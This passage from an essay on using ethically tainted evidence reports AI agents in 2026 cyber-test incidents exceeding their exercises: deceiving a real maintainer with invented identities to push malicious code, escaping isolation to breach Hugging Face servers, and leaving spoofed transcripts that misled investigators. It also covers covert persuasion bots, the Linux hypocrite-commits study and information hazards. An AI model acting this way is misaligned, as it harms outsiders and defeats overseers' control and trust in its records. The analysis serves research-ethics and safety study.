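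Ethical studies aren't always fully open either. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published enough data for others to reproduce their results, but they withheld most of the transcripts because these often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Still, readers can check their numbers, which they can't do with the Zurich researchers' success rates.

### What only a covert study could show

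The Zurich researchers' objection to experiments on paid, knowing participants also applies to these later studies. Hackenburg and colleagues admit that people who would never volunteer may respond differently, and Liu and colleagues want similar tests in "the wild". A reviewer needs to know how much difference this makes, and researchers can partly find out without deceiving anyone who hasn't joined a study.

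For example, they can test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when people think it is human. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot tell some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The chatbot shifted opinions by an average of 0.36 on a five-point scale, and the estimated difference between the two groups was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.033. If participants believed what the chatbot told them, posing as a human added little or nothing. This experiment also involved a lie, but the people who were misled at least knew that they were taking a survey.

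Knowing that someone wants to change your mind seems to matter more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. This supports the Zurich researchers' worry that people become more resistant when they expect persuasion. The experiment also shows that researchers can measure this resistance with consent, by varying what they tell people about the chatbot.

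Studies with consent can measure what people do as well as what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recorded whether people signed real petitions after talking to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the fact-heavy conversations that are best at changing opinions are less effective at getting people to act. That should make a reviewer cautious about predicting behaviour from any measure of opinion, including deltas.

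Unlike these designs, a covert study can still reach people who would never join a study, on subjects they chose themselves, while other users argue with them. It can also show whether a community notices the bots. But the Reddit experiment was less natural than it looks. Chen and colleagues point out that a persuader has to get people's attention before changing their minds, and surveys skip this step by paying people for their attention. The Reddit experiment largely skipped it too, because posters on r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments. Its results don't show how someone scrolling past a political comment would react.

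A field study with consent could come fairly close. Researchers could get permission from a forum's moderators and invite its members to join a six-month study in which some replies to their posts might come from AI. They would randomly assign each volunteer's posts to get a reply from a bot, a recruited human or nobody, and ask for the volunteer's opinion a month later. At the end, they would tell volunteers which replies were artificial and let them withdraw their data. Volunteers would probably be suspicious at first and then mostly forget about the study. The researchers could remind a random half of them every week. If the reminders didn't make the bots less persuasive, the volunteers' awareness of the study would probably matter little.

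A study that asked for consent would miss forum members who refused, and moderators might turn it down, as r/ChangeMyView's moderators say they would have done with the Zurich team. But research with openly labelled bots is possible. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, report that a bot broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. The University of Zurich's political science department funded the work.

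### Adding a tainted study to an average

A reviewer who combines several studies can calculate how much a tainted one matters. In this invented example, four studies measure the same kind of effect. The standard error measures how far chance may have moved each estimate.

| Study | Effect | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study with consent | 0.10 | 0.04 | 625 |
| Second study with consent | 0.12 | 0.04 | 625 |
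| Third study with consent | 0.14 | 0.04 | 625 |
| Tainted study | 0.30 | 0.05 | 400 |

The weights come from inverse-variance pooling, a common way of averaging studies that makes precise ones count for more. Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, and the pooled effect is

sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights

The combined effect for the three studies with consent is 225 ÷ 1,875 = 0.120. Adding the tainted study raises it to 345 ÷ 2,275 = 0.152. Suppose an official will require warning labels on chatbots if the effect is at least 0.15. Whether labels are required then depends on including the tainted study, which looks like a strong reason to include it.

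But the tainted result differs from the average of the others by 0.18, with a standard error of √(0.023² + 0.05²), or about 0.055. If all four studies had measured the same thing equally well, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand times. Persuasion may really be stronger when people don't know about it, or the tainted study may be biased. An official worried about covert persuasion should use 0.30 in the first case and 0.120 in the second, rather than the overall average of 0.152.

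A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study, doesn't solve the problem. With the usual method it gives an average of 0.161 and increases the tainted study's share of the total weight from 18% to 23%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.24, so the official can learn very little from it about which side of her threshold the effect is on. The reviewer would do better to report 0.120 as the average and describe the tainted result separately. With the real studies, she would have to describe it separately, because she can't average deltas with points on an agreement scale.

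### Whether a finding could change a decision

The official in the example cares about the tainted study because it could change what she does. Decision theorists call the benefit she can expect from learning something before she decides the value of information:

value of information = expected loss if she decides now − expected loss if she decides after learning the result

Suppose she is considering a rule that would make forums look for hidden bots, at a cost of £4 million. Covert AI persuasion will do £10 million of harm if it is a serious problem and none if it isn't, and the rule would prevent that harm. She should adopt the rule if she thinks the probability of a serious problem is above 40%, because the expected harm is then greater than the cost.

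At 30% she does nothing, and her expected loss is £3 million. A study that settled the question would lead her to adopt the rule only in the 30% of cases where the problem is serious, so her expected loss would fall to 0.3 × £4 million, or £1.2 million. The study is therefore worth up to £1.8 million to her. A weaker study that could only raise her estimate to 35% or lower it to 25% is worth nothing for this decision, because she wouldn't adopt the rule either way.

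A tainted study is also worth less when there is good evidence from elsewhere. If ethical studies had already convinced her that the probability was 90%, she would adopt the rule at a cost of £4 million. Even a study that settled the question would reduce her expected loss only to £3.6 million, so it would be worth £0.4 million.

Judging tainted studies one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a reviewer's estimate is 30% without two tainted studies, and each would raise it by six points. Neither study alone would take it over her threshold, but together they would, by raising it to 42%. A reviewer with several tainted studies should therefore repeat her sensitivity analysis without each one in turn, and then without any of them.

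She also rarely knows her readers' thresholds, but she can tell them when the study would matter. In the pooling example, including the study changes the decision only for readers whose threshold lies between 0.120 and 0.152, at least if they go by the average alone.

For most decisions about AI persuasion, a review now loses little by leaving out the Reddit success rates. An official who wants to know whether chatbots can change people's minds, or do so better than ordinary people, can rely on the studies whose participants consented. Leaving the rates out would have mattered more in the spring of 2025, before most of those studies had appeared.

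A platform deciding how hard to look for hidden bots has a better reason to care about the experiment, which showed that a small team could keep bots arguing on a large forum for four months and that Reddit restricted 21 of the bots' 34 accounts. None of the studies with consent can show this, because none of them had to avoid detection. But a reviewer can report these facts without relying on the success rates.

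## Can safety tests that harmed people serve as evidence?

Security researchers often want to know how real people respond to an attack, and their tests can reach people who never agreed to take part. Researchers at the University of Minnesota planned such a test in 2020. In 2026, several organisations reached strangers by accident when AI agents they were testing went beyond the exercise.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

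Volunteer and paid developers maintain the core of Linux, a free operating system, and anyone can send them a small change to its code, called a patch. In August 2020, two Minnesota computer scientists, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether an attacker could use patches to slip in security flaws. They sent the maintainers three patches that each fixed a minor bug but also introduced a flaw. The researchers called such patches "hypocrite commits".

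In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) describe some precautions they took. They kept each patch under five lines, and if a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately point out the flaw and supply a correct fix. No flawed patch entered the Linux code. They admitted wasting the maintainers' time.

The University of Minnesota team deceived the Linux maintainers on purpose. The patches came from "false identities", according to a timeline by Linux's advisory board quoted in Machek (2021). The team explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the patches. The Zurich researchers gave a similar reason for their secrecy on Reddit.

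Wu and Lu consulted their university's ethics committee only after people on Twitter had objected to the paper's abstract. The committee decided that the study was not human-subjects research. But IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the paper, later found that the committee had received too little detail about the experiment.

The conference had also made mistakes. Its four reviewers rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions, and nobody followed up when one briefly mentioned ethics. Outside researchers, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, asked the conference to reconsider, but it kept the paper because of the ethics committee's decision. Complaints resumed in April 2021, when the same group sent Linux poor patches from another project. This time the whole programme committee investigated and concluded that the study had breached the Menlo Report, the American guidelines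 for ethical research on computer systems. The committee's chairs planned a vote on retraction.

The researchers withdrew the paper before the vote, saying they did not want to benefit from an improper study or have other researchers copy it (Wu and Lu 2021). These reasons are close to the arguments from complicity and deterrence, although by then the researchers also had good grounds to expect a retraction.

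A reviewer loses little by leaving out the experiment. The programme committee found that the maintainers had rejected the three flawed patches for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves", so the result doesn't show whether they can spot such flaws. Three patches would be too few to show this anyway, because maintainers who accepted 63% of flawed patches would still reject three in a row about one time in twenty. The committee also thought that an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less harmful.

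The paper also included a study that wronged nobody, in which Wu and Lu analysed 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs. A reviewer who wants to know why maintainers miss bugs could use that kind of evidence, preferably by repeating the analysis, because the committee said the paper's technical contributions needed another look. When a paper contains both a covert experiment and an ordinary study of old records, a reviewer can judge them separately.

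The experiment itself took little of the maintainers' time, but dealing with the loss of trust took much more. After the April dispute, Linux's advisory board had to re-review 435 contributions associated with the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board had thanked 85 developers for this work. Only a few of the contributions came from the experiment, but the maintainers could no longer assume that the others were honest.

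The conference responded by setting up an ethics committee that can reject papers whatever their technical merit. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, note, however, that conferences sometimes publish ethically questionable papers and document the concerns. For example, USENIX Security accepted a paper and attached a statement that some of the experiments in it raised significant ethical concerns. Beecher doubted that medical editors could do this without seeming hypocritical, but with the statement attached, anyone who opens the paper at least learns of the problem.

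### The AI Security Institute's incident

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. It had been running an exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network and find protected information. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

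The most serious actions came from an agent running Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected users. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the agent mistook two software developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Some of the agents' other actions had limited effects outside the exercise. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

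AISI had made such behaviour easier. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete as intended. But agents went beyond the exercise even in some runs where they had what they needed to succeed.

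### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents in the two weeks before AISI published its report. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the incidents as the same failure, and most of this table comes from its comparison.

| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached outsiders | AISI allowed internet access | A misconfigured test had internet access | Agents exploited a weakness in a system meant to isolate them |
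| Who noticed first | AISI, within four days | Anthropic, months after the earliest incident | Hugging Face, the company they attacked |
| Who was affected | Developers, GitHub and some of its users | Three organisations | Mainly Hugging Face |
| Outside investigators | METR, with the scope still undecided in August | METR | METR and Redwood Research |

The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, went furthest. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

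METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). But OpenAI limited what they could examine. Three researchers worked on its premises over a total of six days, and OpenAI limited the period in scope to 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking through systems for two months.

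beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces a statement by the investigators that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they explicitly noted. Their analysis is therefore good evidence about the week of the attack, but a reviewer depends mostly on OpenAI for information about the preceding weeks.

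Anthropic gave METR wider access to its own incidents. METR could read transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees could share confidential information with METR. The investigation would run for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend.

The agents' own records can also mislead investigators. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined from the OpenAI incident were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR had used AI models to help read the transcripts, and its chief scientist told The Indian Express that these models were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. AISI received only summaries of the agents' reasoning, which may not match the reasoning itself.

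The first explanation of an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test environment for its cyber incidents. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's later analysis contradicted that explanation and added a fourth incident. Anthropic now describes recurring faults in the models, including biased reasoning. A reviewer who cites an incident report should give its date and check for a later version.

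### What the numbers can support

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. AISI's report is good evidence that an AI agent can deceive a real person in pursuit of a task without anyone telling it to, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. But according to The Hacker News, one Mythos 5 agent left behind an account that agents in three other runs found and used. Those three runs might have stayed within the exercise if the first agent had. If they had, the count would be 7 of 122, or about 6%. The 19 actions are even less suitable for calculating a rate because AISI says they cluster into a few connected behaviours, mostly by a single agent.

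Neither percentage applies to the models as most people use them, because AISI had switched off the filters and some of its instructions were faulty. A different setup could have produced very different results. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 in 100,000, a rate nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's. This gap doesn't measure how much safer its models are, because Anthropic searched a much wider range of tests and counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action in one difficult exercise with open internet access.

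The report also can't rank the models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, which looks like a large difference. Counting runs is fairer:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol runs had been independent and otherwise alike, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. But they were not independent, because the GPT-5.6 Sol run was one of those that used the account left by Mythos 5. AISI also doesn't show that it tested the two models under the same conditions. The Hacker News rightly calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate".

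A better comparison comes from October, when Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the record of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But the 83% applies only to an agent that has already reached that point. In July, Mythos 5 made this attack in only one of 43 runs, or about 2%. A review that quoted only the 83% would greatly exaggerate the danger of an ordinary run.

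In its own experiments, AISI told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and the model attacked about as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). This makes it harder to dismiss the incident as simple mistaken identity. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better in such tests. Better training may explain it, or the newer models may have detected that they were in a test, in which case the replays could make them look safer than they are.

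For most purposes, a reviewer can now cite the July incident to show that the attack happened and rely on the replays for comparisons. The replays wrong nobody new as long as the agents can't contact anyone outside. But they are still tainted by the original wrong, because researchers took their starting point from a real attempt to deceive someone.

### Intention, foreseeability and negligence

In the Linux study, the Minnesota researchers wanted to know how the maintainers would react, so deceiving them was part of the method. AISI was testing whether agents could break into a simulated network, and its exercise would have worked better if the agents had never contacted anyone. The Kantian objection to using people merely as means therefore applies more clearly to the Linux study than to AISI's original test.

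But the accidental test may have been more dangerous. Wu and Lu meant to deceive people, but they knew where their flawed patches were and could stop them from going further. AISI didn't know that one of its agents was offering malicious code to a stranger, and if the maintainer had accepted it, people who used the software could have been harmed too.

How much to blame AISI depends on whether it should have expected this. It says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" once he learned that AISI had combined internet access with disabled filters. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. That announcement was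 a warning about what such agents might do on the internet, although OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier that AISI's agents never faced.

The Hacker News reports that AISI had planned since April to limit which websites the agents could reach, but gave priority to building harder exercises. This is the strongest evidence of negligence, since AISI presumably saw some need for the limits if it planned them.

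Experts disagree about how serious the failure was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agrees that AISI should have monitored the agents from the start. Hobbhahn seems right about the purpose of the test, since a test with every filter on would reveal less about what the models can do. But that doesn't excuse leaving the agents unwatched, because a monitor that stops an agent from contacting a stranger only slightly reduces the test's value.

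AISI's negligence is therefore a milder wrong than planned deception, but not a trivial one. Because AISI has promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, a similar incident in 2027 would be harder to excuse, and reviewers should grade it more severely.

### Telling people and making amends

People wronged by a test have a claim to know what happened. AISI worked with GitHub, where the agents had contacted people, to notify those users and remove what the agents had left behind, and it also contacted other affected parties. Anthropic told the three organisations, which had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face had to discover the attack on its systems itself, and later learned from OpenAI's disclosure who was responsible.

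The Linux case is less clear. Wu and Lu say they reported their findings to the Linux community before submitting the paper. But Linderud and Torres-Arias wrote that members of the core Linux team seemed never to have heard of the work, and the programme committee criticised the lack of debriefing. A report to the community as a whole may not reach the people who answered the emails.

Nobody seems to have offered these people much compensation. AISI's report describes notification and clean-up but no payment to the developers or anyone else who spent time dealing with the attack. The Minnesota team apologised and promised to consult Linux developers in future. One reader on LWN argued that the team should also pay the reviewers for their time, which seems reasonable when the main harm is wasted work. Martin thinks clearer civil liability may help with failures in testing, because the people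 affected could then claim compensation without depending on the tester's goodwill.

Disclosure can be part of making amends because it acknowledges the wrong and can help others avoid repeating it, but it isn't enough by itself. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports in *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* that some commentators suspected that Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful models. The reports contain no evidence of this, but an AI company can gain attention by admitting that its model is dangerous. An admission is better evidence of amends if the organisation also tells the people affected, lets outsiders investigate, and changes how it tests.

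Disclosure can also do further harm if it identifies the people affected. AISI left account and project names out of its report, which protects the developers but makes the report harder to check. The Minnesota researchers faced the same conflict when Linux developers asked to see the flawed patches. They said they would first seek consent from the people who had replied, because publishing the exchanges would identify them. A reviewer usually has no reason to name a targeted developer, even if a journalist has identified them.

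### Would refusing to cite the reports discourage disclosure?

The case for citing incident reports depends on the fact that organisations can often stay silent:

1. Much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the organisations that caused them.
2. Reporting is voluntary, and it brings embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits.
3. If reviewers refuse to use the reports, organisations lose one reason to publish them.
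4. Fewer organisations will then disclose, and others will repeat their mistakes.

The second premise may become less true. US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he wants mandatory reporting. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices that define "control incidents", in which highly capable agents exceed their limits without being instructed to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these practices and argues for a shared system of reporting near misses, so that organisations can compare failures. If regulators enforced mandatory reporting, refusing to cite a report would discourage disclosure much less.

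However, routinely citing incident reports could reward carelessness. Suppose one evaluator isolates its agents properly and finds nothing dramatic, while another fails to isolate its agents and publishes a widely quoted incident report. The careless evaluator avoids the work of taking precautions and becomes better known. Reviewers who value striking behaviour over sound methods would strengthen this incentive.

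Credit for disclosure could reconcile the two arguments if it is large enough to make disclosing an accident better than hiding it, but too small to make having the accident worthwhile. Suppose an evaluator that discloses an accident loses 10 units through embarrassment and legal trouble. If it hides the accident, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing 30 units, which is an average loss of 3. Disclosing is then better than hiding if the credit is worth more than 7 units, but the evaluator benefits from the accident only if the credit is worth more than 10. Credit worth between 7 and 10 units would therefore meet both conditions.

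These numbers are invented, and the safe range is narrower if a careless evaluator also saves money on precautions. Still, the example shows why a reviewer can credit an organisation for reporting an accident without treating the accident as an achievement. The reviewer might cite AISI's report as evidence that the behaviour occurred, mention that AISI had failed to monitor the agents, and give more attention to contained experiments on the same question. An organisation that hid an incident until its victims exposed it deserves no credit for candour, though readers may still need the facts.

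The argument from disclosure gives little reason to use the Linux study. Wu and Lu planned the experiment so that they could publish it, so refusing to use it would deny them the reward they expected rather than punish them for admitting an accident.

### Harm to testers and data labellers

Tests can also harm the people who carry them out. A red-teamer may spend weeks drawing violent or suicidal material out of a chatbot. Data labellers read the outputs and mark them as harmful or harmless so that developers can score or train the system. A developer that overlooks its red-teamers in the way Bo and colleagues describe may never record whether the work made anyone ill, which would leave a reviewer without the information needed to grade the harm.

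People can agree to do a job and still be wronged by it. A volunteer who has seen examples of the material and can stop at any time has given something close to informed consent, but a contractor hasn't if she learns what the work involves on her first day and would lose her income by refusing it. Both could have contributed to the same set of labels.

If an employer harms its labellers by not supporting them, an evaluation that uses their labels is ethically tainted under the definition used here, but refusing to use it may be a poor remedy. One set of labels can go into many evaluations, and the labellers may want people to use their work, since it can spare others from seeing the same material. The case for refusal is stronger if the employer still treats labellers the same way and wants to use the evaluation to persuade a regulator that its product is safe.

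Distress can also make the results less accurate. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 outputs are severely harmful, and labellers skip 20 of these because they can't bear to read them. If the developer drops the skipped outputs, it will report 80 harmful outputs out of 980, or 8.2% instead of 10%. The most disturbing outputs would be the most likely to be left out. Labellers who become used to violent material may also start marking it as mild. Both problems would make the system look safer than it is. A developer can check for them by reporting how many outputs its labellers skipped and whether their marks changed during a shift.

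Using an AI model to read the material would spare people some of this work. But METR had trouble with credulous models, which suggests that a model can miss what a careful person would catch, at least when it reads another model's reasoning. After its incident, AISI combined automated scanning with review by experts. A developer could similarly have a model sort disturbing outputs first, then ask people to check only a sample. It could give these reviewers short shifts, psychological support and the right to refuse.

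## If a study is ethical but its findings are dangerous, should they be cited?

A study can treat its participants well and still put other people in danger. If its published results later help someone make a weapon, the victims will probably never have heard of the study. The participants' consent doesn't cover the victims, because people can accept a risk only on their own behalf.

Researchers who publish dangerous findings need to show that publishing does enough good to justify the added danger, and a reviewer who repeats those findings needs to show the same about repeating them. Requiring everyone's consent before publishing anything that somebody might misuse would be absurd, since even a chemistry textbook puts strangers at some small risk.

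A reviewer who spreads a dangerous finding acts before the harm happens, whereas someone who cites the Reddit experiment acts after it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the reviewer could therefore be complicit in the harm if she should have foreseen it. She can also help prevent it by leaving out information.

### Results and instructions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for this problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A false recipe for a poison, by contrast, might only waste an attacker's time.

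The headline result of an uplift study is how much the AI system helped people with a hazardous task. The operational detail is what someone would need to do the task themselves, such as a working protocol or the questions that got useful answers out of a chatbot. Most readers of a review need only the headline result, which is usually safe to report.

But a headline can be hazardous too. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates a risk even without data. Attention hazards come from drawing notice to something that people could already have known. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give the example of al-Qaeda, which was prompted to start its own biological weapons programme by American worry about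 bioterrorism.

This example is a reason to be careful, but not to avoid discussing AI and weapons altogether. Governments and companies already discuss the possibility openly, so another review that mentions it is unlikely to give anyone the idea. Singling out a neglected method as the most promising would be riskier, even if every fact used were already public.

### A trial with laboratory novices

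A reviewer can report much about the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology without giving instructions. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. No one taught either group how to do the tasks.

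The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks in the trial. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

| What the ratio compares | Success with AI ÷ success without | 95% interval |
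|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, estimated by the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, estimated by the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval ranges from a moderate decrease in the chance of success to a more than 2.5-fold increase.

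The models are also old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 in August 2025. The developers have since released stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. But the models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests, so in that respect the trial did resemble a bad case.

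The researchers treated their participants properly. An IRB approved the protocol, and participants gave written consent, received hourly pay and could withdraw without penalty. To reduce the danger to everyone else, the researchers used harmless materials and designed the tasks so that their products did not combine into something dangerous. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the study's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had representatives on the board. That is a modest conflict of interest, though for a study of this kind it isn't obvious which way it would bias the board.

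### What the averages leave out

A reviewer who reported only the success rates, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, would reveal nothing dangerous but would mislead her readers, who might conclude that AI gives novices no help with biology. Only nine people finished across both groups, and if two more in the AI group had finished, that group would have led by 7.8% to 6.6%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

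The 1.42 can also mislead if it appears alone. A reader who knows that the core sequence has three tasks might cube it and conclude that AI makes the whole sequence almost three times as likely to succeed. The researchers estimate 1.32 for the sequence. Multiplying the ratios is wrong because success at each task affects who attempts the next, and people who do well at one task tend to do well at others. The reviewer should give both figures.

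She should also report that AI users got further even when they didn't finish. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is still an aggregate result and of very little use to an attacker, but it suggests that AI helped people start and make progress more than it helped them succeed. That may be the trial's most important result for an official who worries about next year's models.

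With these additions, a review aimed at policymakers loses little by leaving out the rest, but people who design safeguards would miss some of it. A developer would want to know which requests drew useful answers from the models, and a laboratory supplier would want to know which step stopped most beginners. An attacker would want the same information. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. In this case the researchers have already published their results task by task, after the board considered the risks, so a safeguard designer can follow the citation. A reviewer with unpublished transcripts from a similar trial would need to be more careful.

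### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 and 2012, virologists argued fiercely about whether to publish dangerous details. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals in the laboratory. More than half of the people known to have caught the natural virus had died, but it did not pass from person to person. Supporters thought the research would help health authorities recognise dangerous strains in nature, while opponents feared it would help someone start a pandemic.

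The US government sought advice from its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 against publishing either paper in full, because it thought the danger outweighed the benefit to science and public health. It recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that certain authorised researchers would still have received those details.

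Three months later the board changed its mind. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that it voted unanimously for full publication of a revised version of one paper, and by 12 to 6 for the other. Its members had come to think the research less dangerous than it first appeared. In *One Study, Two Paths*, Ken Berns, who sat on the board, gave another reason: there was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to set one up. American policy made this harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that since 1985 it had allowed only for open publication or classification as a government secret.

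So the reversal is weak evidence that publishing the details was safe. If Berns is right, the board gave up on restricting access partly because it was impractical, and a third of the members still voted against publishing one of the papers. The attempt at secrecy also came late, since Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in September 2011, months before the board voted. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public quarrel over whether to release something draws attention to it and shows people with bad intentions which approaches experts fear most. Researchers who expect a dangerous result would do better to agree beforehand on who will see the details.

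Both papers are famous and have been in print since 2012, so citing them reveals nothing new. A reviewer still has no reason to describe how the teams changed the virus.

### The drug-discovery experiment

In the other well-known case, the researchers decided for themselves where to stop. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, was invited to speak at a Swiss conference about how such software might help someone make chemical weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts that the company's researchers, led by Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. Within hours it had proposed 40,000, including a known nerve agent, but the researchers made none of them.

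The result alarmed the researchers, who wondered if they had already gone too far by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list or test anything on it. They published a short paper as a warning, but according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, they withheld the operational detail. They also proposed that researchers in their field share code and data only on request.

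Bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the researchers were exactly right to stop, because they had already shown that there could be a threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, found the evidence less convincing. She said that what seems possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice, and thought that new controls might be premature.

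Both of them seem right. The experiment shows that someone can easily use drug-design software to design toxic molecules. It doesn't show how many of the 40,000 molecules are as poisonous as the software predicted, or how hard they would be to make. Finding out would have meant creating the information that the researchers were trying not to create. A reviewer can cite the paper as evidence that the software is easy to misuse, but should say that nobody has tested the molecules. If she writes that AI "discovered 40,000 chemical weapons", she exaggerates the evidence and draws more attention to the danger.

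### What AI developers publish

Most evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from outside academic papers. When a developer releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card or model report) describing its safety tests. These typically check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

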